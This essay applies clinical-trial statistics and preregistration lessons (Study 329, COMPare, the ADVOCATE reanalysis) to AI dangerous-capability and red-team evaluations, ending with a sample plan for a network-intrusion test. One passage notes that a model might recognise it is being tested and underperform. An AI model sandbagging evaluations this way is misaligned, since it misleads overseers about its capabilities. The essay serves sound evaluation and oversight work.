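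Hirshberg and Katz, who worked for AstraZeneca, put the cost of these trials at hundreds of millions of dollars and feared that this could draw money away from studying other risks. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*, a 2017 review, reported that more than 160,000 patients had enrolled in them since 2008. The rate at which diabetes drugs entered mid-stage trials fell by 31% relative to a comparison group of drugs, although more of the remaining drugs worked in new ways. Some sponsors had already applied for approval when the guidance came out. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that one of them, Takeda, might be refused approval for alogliptin for lack of heart data.

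The money bought much better evidence. The number of cardiovascular events available for review rose from 40 before the guidance to 1,222 in the later trial for saxagliptin, from 38 to 1,302 for liraglutide, and from 18 to 621 for alogliptin. If 18 events had split evenly between two equal groups, the confidence interval for the risk ratio would have run from about 0.4 to 2.5. That would count as no significant difference, but it would not rule out a doubling of risk. *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* lists a trial of lixisenatide with a ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.17. That trial also found no significant difference, but it ruled out a 30% increase in risk.

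By October 2018, eight drugs had completed such trials. None had shown excess cardiovascular risk, and some had reduced the risk. In the liraglutide trial, for example, the ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.97. The trials also found harms for which nobody had set a margin, including more hospital stays for heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations with canagliflozin.

The FDA then asked another panel whether all new diabetes drugs should still have to rule out an unacceptable risk, even without a warning sign. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of ten to nine in favor. Most members wanted to drop the two-step rule, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. FDA's draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) went further. It withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced the universal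 margin with a minimum amount of testing, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials, 500 patients treated for two years or more, and 600 with established cardiovascular disease. The FDA may still ask a sponsor to collect enough events to exclude a meaningful risk if it has a particular concern.

An AI developer could borrow both versions. It could require a minimum amount of elicitation and testing for every model and reserve the expensive study with a margin for models that show a warning sign. I would be slower than the FDA to relax the margin, though.

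Clean results for eight AI models are weaker evidence about a ninth than clean results for eight diabetes drugs, because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. Even for the drugs, most of the 2018 panel did not want to assume that one drug's results held for others of the same type. The two-step rule also relied on the FDA's power to act after approval. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

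### Fifty-nine failures in a row

Many capability tests have no comparison group. Testers give the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and count its successes. If it never succeeds, the developer still needs an upper bound on its success rate, because a model that occasionally succeeds may fail every time in a short test.

If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is just under 5% after 59 attempts with no successes, and about 14% after 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

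A developer with a margin of 5% could therefore set its rule-out criterion as no successes in 59 attempts. But a fairly safe model, with a true success rate of 1%, would fail this test 45% of the time. Allowing one success in 93 attempts gives the same protection against a dangerous model, and the 1% model would then fail only about 24% of the time. The developer has to pick one rule before it starts, however. If it runs 59 attempts and then adds another 34 to try to pass under the second rule whenever it sees exactly one success, it will clear a model with a true rate of 5% about 7.5% of the time.

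Whether 5% is low enough depends on the threat. At that rate, an attacker who can freely make twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 clean attempts to rule out a rate of 1% and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Running thousands of attempts is cheap when they are short and automated, but not when each one takes a full day of computing or requires a human expert.

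### Ten tests and one verdict

If a sponsor tests a useless drug on twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% false-positive rate, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. It could then present that finding as its main result, as audits of published trials have found researchers doing. Capability tests have the same multiplicity problem, so a developer that runs several needs a rule for combining their results.

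Developers have an incentive to pass their own models. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the developer can choose which test counts after seeing the results, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 40%. The developer could instead require the model to pass all ten tests, but safe models would then fail more often. The table uses a probability of 0.8 that a safe model passes each test.

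| Rule | Chance of clearing a dangerous model | Chance of clearing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one test named in advance | 5% | 80% |
| Pass any one of ten | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Pass all ten | 5% or less | 11% |

Requiring a model to pass all ten tests keeps the chance of clearing a dangerous model at 5% or less. This holds even if the tests are not independent and the model is dangerous in only one of the ten ways, because it must still pass the test for that danger. But a safe model would almost never pass all ten. To have an 80% chance of doing so, it would need about a 98% chance of passing each one, which would require much larger tests.

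The right rule depends on what the tests measure. If each covers a different route to serious harm, such as acquiring a pathogen or attacking a power grid, a good result on one doesn't offset a bad result on another, and the model should have to pass them all. If the ten tests are rough measures of the same ability, requiring a pass on all of them mostly penalizes models for failing by chance, and the developer should instead name one test as primary or combine them into a single score. It could also accept a pass on any one test if it cut each test's chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model tenfold, to 0.5%. Any of these rules is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

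### Three proposals from 2026

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should worry more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. This reverses the usual priorities of behavioral science. They recommend 95% power, meaning a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. In the earlier example, where the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, this takes about 134 people per group, compared with about 80 at the more common 80% power. When a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming safety.

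High power and a low upper bound serve much the same purpose, but researchers calculate power before the study, from guesses about how many people will finish and how many will drop out. If the guesses are wrong, the true power is lower than the stated figure, whereas the confidence interval comes out wider, which readers can see.

Vaccaro and colleagues' choice of measure is less convincing. They use the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, and give a fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying effect. As in Anthropic's acquisition trial, a study can't record a fivefold uplift if the comparison group scores above 20%. They also treat an infinite ratio, where people without the model score zero, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small study, a zero score could easily happen by chance. If none of ten people in the comparison group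 finish, the true completion rate could still be as high as 26%.

They also favor lenient corrections for multiple testing. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests, so a study with ten outcomes would use 0.005 for each instead of 0.05. With 80 people per group, the stricter cutoff would cut the chance of detecting the doubling from 79% to about 48%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

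By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance cutoff of 0.005 for any novel claim about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false findings in a young field set bad precedents. That cutoff makes sense for a claim that AI improves people's work, but in a study looking for dangerous uplift, it would make the danger harder to find. The guidelines do suggest equivalence tests for small or absent effects, and they recommend that researchers state whether a study is testing for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

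Much of this disagreement goes away if the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. A stricter cutoff then makes the model harder to clear, so it both protects the public and guards against false claims. It also requires more testing. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 104 attempts without a success at a one-sided cutoff of 0.005, compared with 59 at 0.05.

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur proposes that developers register the harm rate each test can detect, along with the decision rule, and then claim no more than the test supports. The calculation compares two hypotheses, a worrying harm rate and one half as high, and measures how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, a clean result is good evidence if the worrying rate is 1%, because it shifts the odds toward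 the safer hypothesis about fourteenfold. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the shift is only about 1.3-fold, which is almost no evidence.

Kaur also offers a way to choose the error rate, which most studies set by convention. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are below 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, the developer would need 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%. People will disagree, probably by a lot, about the relative harms and the starting odds, but these are the questions they should be debating.

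### Independence, representative tasks and full elicitation

All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Evaluators often run a model several times on each of a few tasks, or write many prompts from one template, and the results then tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ measures how alike they are. With ten attempts at each of six tasks and a modest ρ of 0.1, sixty attempts carry about as much information as 32. If all sixty fail, the upper bound is roughly 9%, not 5%. (Kaur cautions that putting the corrected number into the formula is only an approximation.)

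Published reports often leave out what readers need to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early model, for which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers could work out a rate per prompt but not per response, which is what users receive. The problem can be worse with human testers, because an expert who spends a day adjusting each prompt in light of the last has made only one attempt, however many prompts it took.

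The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones tested. Fifty-nine failures on simulated networks can't establish with certainty how a model would perform on real ones, and no number of further simulated trials would change that. Kaur found that AdvBench and another common test set differed considerably from a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That difference matters less for catastrophic-risk tests, which are concerned with serious attackers rather than ordinary users. There is no large public collection of serious attackers' prompts.

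Gringras found that turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks, partly because the two forms need different grading. A margin of 2 points therefore means little unless the test has the same form as the use that matters. Averages can also hide large differences between models. Under a scaffold that breaks each question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. A developer that wants to clear one model needs a bound for that model, measured in the form in which people will use it.

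Weak elicitation is the hardest problem, because reversing the hypotheses doesn't solve it and a larger sample can make it worse. Suppose a model can raise the completion rate from 20% to 40%, but half the participants barely use it, so the study measures an increase of only 10 points. With 200 people per group and a margin of 15 points, the upper bound on the increase is about 18 points, and the model correctly fails. With 1,000 per group, the upper bound is about 14 points, and the dangerous model passes. Hirshberg and Katz describe the same dilution in drug trials. In one large trial of a cholesterol drug, 17% of the placebo group started other lipid treatments, compared with 8% of the group on the drug, which may have helped to hide the drug's effect.

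Kaur's answer is a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The testers run their whole procedure on it and record how often they elicit the capability. They also need to know how often the procedure gives a positive result for an acceptable model. If these rates are 90% and 10%, one failed attempt to elicit the capability from a new model raises the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. If they are 90% and 85%, it raises them only 1.5-fold. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rates. A positive control can still mislead if the new model recognizes that it is being tested and underperforms while the reference model does not, because the calculation then overstates the evidence for safety.

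## Registering the plan: what outcome switching does and how it was caught

Choosing a margin or an error rate in advance gives no protection if the company can quietly replace it after seeing the results. In medicine, the best-documented version of this is outcome switching, in which researchers report a different main outcome from the one they planned without disclosing the change.

Suppose the heart failure pill had failed its trial. Of the 1,000 patients on placebo, 200 died or were hospitalized, compared with 190 of the 1,000 on the pill (p ≈ 0.57). The sponsor also measured a dozen other outcomes, and patients on the pill did better on one of them, the six-minute walk (p = 0.03). The sponsor then publishes a paper about the pill's effect on exercise capacity. The methods section gives walking distance as the primary endpoint, and the hospital stays appear in a late table or not at all.

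Every number in that paper may be accurate, but readers who haven't seen the original plan can't tell that the 0.03 is the best of thirteen results. They will assume it came from a single test that the sponsor committed to beforehand.

### Protocols, registers and rules

The oldest safeguard is the protocol, which an ethics committee has to approve before the trial starts, so somebody outside the sponsor holds a dated copy. The statistical analysis plan can come later, but statisticians should finish it before anyone sees results by treatment group. For a long time outsiders could make little use of either document, because sponsors and committees kept them in their files.

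Public registers let anyone read part of a trial's plan. The US National Library of Medicine has run the largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. Each entry lists the trial's primary and secondary outcomes and the time frame for measuring them. Sponsors can edit an entry, but the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates.

Many researchers did not register their trials until journal editors made it a condition of publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would not publish a trial that began enrolling after July 1, 2005 unless the researchers had registered it before the first patient enrolled. The rule did not affect sponsors that preferred not to publish, so in 2007 Congress required sponsors of most drug trials beyond phase 1 to register within 21 days of enrolling the first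 patient, and generally to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary endpoint. The law set fines of up to $10,000 a day for failing to register or report, but none for changing an outcome. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021.

The SPIRIT checklist covers trial protocols, and the CONSORT checklist covers published reports. Authors following CONSORT have long been expected to report every planned outcome and to declare any change made after the trial began, with the reason. The 2025 editions of both checklists include an item on where readers can find the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan, and CONSORT now also includes one on identifying unplanned analyses. Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, but each decides how strictly to apply it.

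### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 between 1994 and 1998, before any of the public safeguards existed. Doctors at 12 North American centers randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol named two primary endpoints, both using the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. The first was the average fall in score. The second was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell to 8 or below or dropped by at least half.

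Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either primary outcome. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), a reanalysis of the company's data, found that average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (p = 0.20). The planned secondary outcomes also showed no significant benefit.

In a 2001 journal article, Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors nevertheless presented paroxetine as safe and effective for teenagers. According to MDedge, earlier critics concluded that the authors had introduced new outcome measures and blurred the line between primary and secondary ones. The article reported four significant results for paroxetine, none of them on an outcome in the protocol. One was the share of patients whose score fell to 8 or below, which was only half of the planned definition of response.

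In 2008 Jon Jureidini, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, and two colleagues counted at least 27 outcomes the company had tested, and only those four favored paroxetine. Four is more than the one or two that chance alone would produce on average. But all four measured improvement in the same patients' depression, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence.

The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among patients on paroxetine. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, Le Noury and colleagues had the original case report forms for 34% of the participants. In these forms they found events they considered suicidal that the company had filed under terms such as "mood lability". Comparing the planned outcomes with the published ones would not have revealed this, because the protocol didn't specify how to classify side effects.

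Two of the seven reanalysts had done paid or expert work for the plaintiffs' side in lawsuits over paroxetine, which is a reason to double-check their judgments about individual side effects. It matters less for the finding on effectiveness, because the team used GSK's protocol, got GSK's approval for their analysis plan, and posted detailed data tables and code for others to check.

The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that the company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, and that a hired medical writer drafted it. Keller and the other authors have denied that it was ghostwritten. New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a range of charges, including an allegation that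 it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article.

The journal attached its first warning, an expression of concern, on September 30, 2025. Three weeks earlier, an attorney had sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in 2026, Retraction Watch reported in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

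### How often reports depart from plans

Study 329 could have been an exception. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues tested this in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004). They used the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg to compare the protocols of randomized trials approved in 1994 and 1995 with the published articles, which they found for 102 trials.

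In 82 of these trials, the researchers had named a primary outcome in the protocol, the article or both. In 51 of the 82 (62%), the two documents disagreed in some major way. Some trials had more than one kind of discrepancy:

| What the article did with a primary outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reported a planned primary outcome as something less | 26 |
| Left a planned primary outcome out | 20 |
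| Promoted a lesser outcome to primary | 12 |
| Introduced a primary outcome absent from the protocol | 11 |

None of these articles mentioned an amendment. Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the protocols and articles for all 42 trials clearly showed otherwise.

The evidence that researchers were dropping failures and promoting successes is mixed. The discrepancies favored statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and in the other 21 they went both ways or Chan and colleagues couldn't tell. Some researchers may just have written poor protocols. The bias was clearer in how fully they reported each outcome. For effectiveness outcomes, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones. That could mean,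 for example, that readers get usable data on 71% of the significant outcomes and 50% of the rest.

Researchers outside industry also depart from their plans. Industry was the sole funder of 61% of the Danish trials with major discrepancies and 49% of the others. The US government funded STAR*D, a highly influential study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails. In *Restoring STAR\*D*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain that the study's major publications departed from the analysis in the protocol, and that earlier reanalyses had found lower remission rates than those publications reported. They reanalyzed another part of the study according to the original plan.

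The Danish trials predate public registers, so they can't show whether registration helped. By late 2015 registration was routine. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks that autumn. They compared each report with the protocol or, if no suitable protocol was public, with the register entry from before the trial began. They did not fault authors for declared changes.

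Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 74 of 97 planned primary outcomes and 450 of 818 secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

The 87% figure overstates how often trials misreported their primary outcomes. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, authors correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, but 20 of the 22 trials had a discrepancy, mostly because reports omitted secondary outcomes or added new ones. Goldacre and colleagues also didn't judge whether any switch changed a trial's conclusion. Their results show that registration had not made reports match plans, but they don't show how many of the mismatches misled anyone.

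### What the editors replied

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* received seven between them and posted them all online immediately.

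Editors at *JAMA* replied that errors in register entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registers. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's trained team one to seven hours per trial. They also said that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although the journal was on the public list of endorsers. Editors at both journals said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, but the reports in the study included an average of more than five undeclared new ones each.

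In one exchange, the *New England Journal* editors made the kind of mistake that outcome switching relies on. The researchers had planned to measure whether patients were free of a virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors insisted that the paper reported this result, but the measurement they pointed to was taken in the fourth week of treatment.

The *Annals* editors' better objection was that register entries are often vague or out of date and that the protocol is a more reliable guide. Goldacre and colleagues agreed that the protocol should come first, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. For one of those trials, they found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol, and a researcher with three plans can usually report outcomes that match one of them.

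### Antidepressants in FDA files and in journals

Audits that start from journal articles miss unpublished trials, but the FDA's files include them. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* explains that companies must register with the FDA in advance the trials they intend to use to support an approval, so the agency's reviews list all of these trials with their results.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, and colleagues used these reviews to check the published record of 12 antidepressants. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* summarizes their data, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published all but one. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and published three as negative or questionable. A doctor reading every journal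 article would have seen 48 apparent successes in 51 trials. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the drugs' estimated effects were 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA data than in the journals.

Most of this distortion came from trials that went unpublished rather than from switched outcomes. Comparing plans with articles could have caught only the 11 rewritten trials, and Turner's team had to use some judgment in deciding what impression an article gave. All 12 drugs still beat placebo overall in the FDA's version of the data, so the data don't show that the drugs are useless.

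### Did registration make a difference?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

One explanation is that registration stopped researchers from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the data. But ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so none of the earlier trials could have registered there, and the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around that time. Ordinary heart care improved a great deal over those decades, which left new treatments less room to help, and researchers may already have tested their most promising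 ideas. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether the later trials were more likely to compare the treatment with an active drug, or less likely to have industry co-sponsors, and neither explained the drop.

Success rates can also fall long after registration has become standard. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials from leading journals. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period had only five trials, so the trend is uncertain, but registration is unlikely to have caused it. Large trials quite often find no significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* counted 120 very large trials in various fields, of which 33 found a significant benefit on the primary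 outcome.

There are similar arguments about the antidepressant fluoxetine, which looked better than placebo for children in early trials and less so in later ones. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl considers preregistration as one possible reason for the change, along with sponsors' influence and patients' guesses about which treatment they were receiving.

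A second look at antidepressants gives better evidence because it compares journal articles with the FDA's files in each period instead of just counting successes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) added 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged half of these trials positive, almost the same proportion as for the older drugs. But companies published 47% of the negative trials in a way that agreed with the FDA's conclusion, up from 11%. Journal articles still exaggerated the drugs' effects, but by about half as much as before.

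That improvement came after the journal rule, and much of it came after the 2007 law. It also came after the Study 329 lawsuit and, for some of the articles, after Turner's 2008 paper had embarrassed the industry. Four drugs are too few to tell how much each contributed. The findings suggest that something about the new arrangements worked, but also that more than half of the negative trials still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form.

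### When a change is legitimate

A rule against all changes would be a mistake. Chan and colleagues give two good reasons for abandoning a planned primary outcome: a practical obstacle may make it impossible to measure, or new evidence may show that the measurement is unreliable. The *Annals* editors were right when they told Goldacre's team that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT already allows changes as long as authors declare them.

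Suppose a pandemic starts halfway through the heart failure trial. Hospitals fill up and send all but the sickest heart patients to outpatient clinics, so a hospital stay now indicates more severe illness than it did when the sponsor wrote the protocol. The sponsor decides to count urgent clinic visits as well. This change is legitimate if the people making it haven't seen any results by treatment group, the amendment has a date that outsiders can verify, the final report mentions the change, and the reason for it would be equally good whichever group was ahead. The last condition is the hardest for outsiders to check, and the first is the strongest reason to believe it has been met.

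A late change can still be worth reporting. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it ended, partly so that readers could compare it with earlier audits, and they disclosed the additions. Readers can use those figures but should give them less weight than the planned ones.

The recent ADVOCATE trial shows why the timing of a change matters even when the change looks like a correction. The trial compared avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, with a tapering course of the steroid prednisone in 331 patients. The FDA had told the developer, ChemoCentryx, that it would consider approval only if significantly more patients on avacopan were in sustained remission after a year. A committee that did not know which drug each patient had received decided who was in remission.

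The FDA described what happened next in its *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026). The trial's contractor locked the database and revealed the treatment groups on November 5, 2019. The p-value for sustained remission was 0.1025, so the trial had failed. ChemoCentryx staff who had seen the results then picked nine patients and asked for a new decision on each. The new decisions counted five more patients on avacopan as being in sustained remission. The company locked the database again on November 20 and got a p-value of 0.0132. It submitted only the second analysis, and the FDA approved the drug in 2021.

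Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but argued that the new decisions corrected errors. Its argument has merit for at least one patient, whose record contained a data entry mistake. The doctor who made the new decisions also did not know which drug each patient had taken.

But the bias came from the choice of patients. Any large trial contains borderline cases and small errors, some that help the drug and some that hurt it. If a company looks for them only after a failure, and mostly where a correction would help, it can make corrections that are each defensible and still end up with a false result. Three of the nine patients were on prednisone, but reclassifying them could not affect the one-year comparison. In an arm of about 166 patients, reclassifying five raised the remission rate by three percentage points.

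Amgen later had the Duke Clinical Research Institute repeat the decisions without knowing which treatment each patient had received. RheumNow reported in July 2026 that 61.4% of patients on avacopan were in sustained remission, compared with 52.4% on prednisone. This showed that avacopan was not unacceptably worse than prednisone, but no longer showed that it was better. Amgen said that the totality of the evidence still favored the drug. The FDA had already rejected the idea of rescuing the trial with a new review, reasoning that each unplanned reanalysis gives an ineffective drug another chance to pass.

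### Who compares the plan with the report

In most of these cases, somebody already had both the trial's plan and the published paper. The Danish committees had kept the protocols on file for about eight years when Chan and colleagues asked to see them. Outsiders could find a pre-trial protocol for 19 of the 22 *New England Journal* trials. Registration makes it possible to compare the plan with the paper, and the prospect of exposure may deter some researchers, but at most journals nobody treated the comparison as part of their job. Goldacre's team did compare them, but could only write letters to the journals about the discrepancies it found.

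FDA reviewers do make the comparison, and the agency can refuse a license. This is probably why the 11 antidepressant trials that journals reported as successes were still recorded as failures in the FDA's files. But the agency had no power over the journal articles, which were what most doctors read. Sasich (2015) pointed out in *Paroxetine and Study 329* that the FDA had disclosed on its website in 1998 that paroxetine had not been shown to be safe and effective in children, yet Keller's article was still published three years later.

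Even the FDA can only check the plan against what a company gives it. ADVOCATE was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, but comparing the register with the published paper would not have exposed the problem, because the company had changed patients' results, not the definition of the endpoint. In December 2020 an FDA reviewer asked when the company had finalized its analysis plan and revealed the treatment groups. The company mentioned the November 20 database lock in its answer but left out the earlier one.

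The first analysis came to light because ChemoCentryx's shareholders sued for securities fraud. Their expert witness, Marc Walton, described it in a report filed with the court in May 2025. The shareholders lost, but the FDA read the report and demanded the company's records. In June 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its paper on the trial at the request of two of the academic authors, according to *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The retraction came two months after the FDA's notice, whereas the journal that published Study 329 took 24 years to attach a warning.

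To catch a switch like the one in ADVOCATE, a reviewer needs the plan, the first analysis, and a reliable record of when anyone saw that analysis. The reviewer also needs a way to penalize a company that withholds them.

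## Writing and lodging the plan for an AI evaluation

ChemoCentryx took fifteen days to turn a failed trial into a successful one, but an AI developer that dislikes a test result can change the prompt, rerun the test overnight and publish only the second set of scores. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that this flexibility makes advance plans even more important for AI than for research on people. A psychologist has to recruit and pay participants, which limits how many versions of an experiment they can try. With AI models, another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and there are many more details to vary.

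Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in details such as the model family, the model's standing instructions and the handling of outliers. Some showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who ran them all could have published whichever result they liked, and readers of the paper would not have known about the others.

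### A sample plan

The table's middle column is a short plan for a hypothetical test of whether a model working alone can break into a company's computer network. The developer wants to rule out a success rate of 5% or more across such networks. The last column gives one way the developer could quietly change each item after seeing the scores.

| Item | Sample plan | Possible switch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
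| Model checkpoint (the saved version tested) | One named checkpoint, identified by a digital fingerprint; further training requires a new plan | Test an early, weaker checkpoint and release a later one |
| Safeguards | Off, in a version trained not to refuse | Report scores from the version that refuses |
| Elicitation effort | Three engineers spend two weeks on 20 practice networks, then freeze the prompts | Stop improving the prompts while scores are still low |
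| Tools | Command line and standard scanning software; no web search | Remove a tool that helped the model |
| Attempts per task | Five runs on each of 93 networks; one successful run counts as breaking in | Count only the first run |
| Computing budget | Six hours per run | Report a set of shorter runs |
| Grader | A script checks whether the model copied a planted file | Also require the model to avoid detection |
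| Exclusions | Repeat a crashed run once; if it crashes again, count the network as a success | Discard successes as unrealistic |
| Stopping rule | All 93 networks, with no scores seen before the end | Stop early after a run of failures |
| Rule-out criterion | At most one network broken into | Allow two after seeing two |
| Action | 0–1: ordinary safeguards. 2–8: stricter safeguards and a larger test. 9 or more: no release until outside testers have checked the stricter safeguards | Treat "cannot rule out" as "below the threshold" |

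If at most one success in 93 is allowed, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass only 5% of the time, and it would have about a 4% chance of succeeding nine or more times. Two to eight successes are consistent with true rates on either side of 5%, so the plan treats the danger as neither ruled out nor established.

Changing a single row can reverse the verdict. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of single runs. With five independent runs per network, it would break into nearly 10% of the networks, and its chance of passing would be below 0.1%. If the developer later counted only the first run on each network, that chance would rise to about 44%, even though the scores were the same.

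The exclusion rule is deliberately harsh and counts crashed runs as successes. If they counted as failures, unreliable servers would make the model look safer. This rule gives the developer a reason to fix the servers before the evaluation starts.

The developer can't include the final prompts when it first lodges the plan, because its engineers haven't written them yet. Vaccaro's template for registering AI experiments lets researchers register in stages, as long as they set the rules for later stages in advance. Here, the developer would lodge the plan, let the engineers work on the practice networks, and lodge the finished prompts before the scored runs begin. As a positive control, it should also test the whole procedure on a model known to break into about half of such networks. If that model broke into fewer than 10 of 30 spare networks, which would happen by chance only about 2% of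 the time, the procedure would be too weak to clear any model.

Published studies have already run into problems with several of these items. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers from a study of scaffolds because they came from an older version of Google's Gemini, not the version under test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes testing software that checks the model's identifier after every call and stops the run if the identifier doesn't match the registered version.

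Gringras also found that the choice of grader could change the conclusions. Detecting refusals with a keyword search instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a claim that a model cannot do something describes the limits of the test setup, not of the model, if it doesn't state the elicitation budget.

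### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

The STREAM standard covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A reader can give a model report one point, half a point or nothing for each of the standard's 28 items. Two of the items deal directly with criteria set in advance.

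To earn half credit on item 1(ii), the developer must say, for each test, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether it set them before or after running the test. The strongest evidence is a score that crosses a "rule in" or "rule out" threshold, which gives high confidence that the capability is present or absent, respectively.

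McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices with a science background score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of that ability and lead to further testing.

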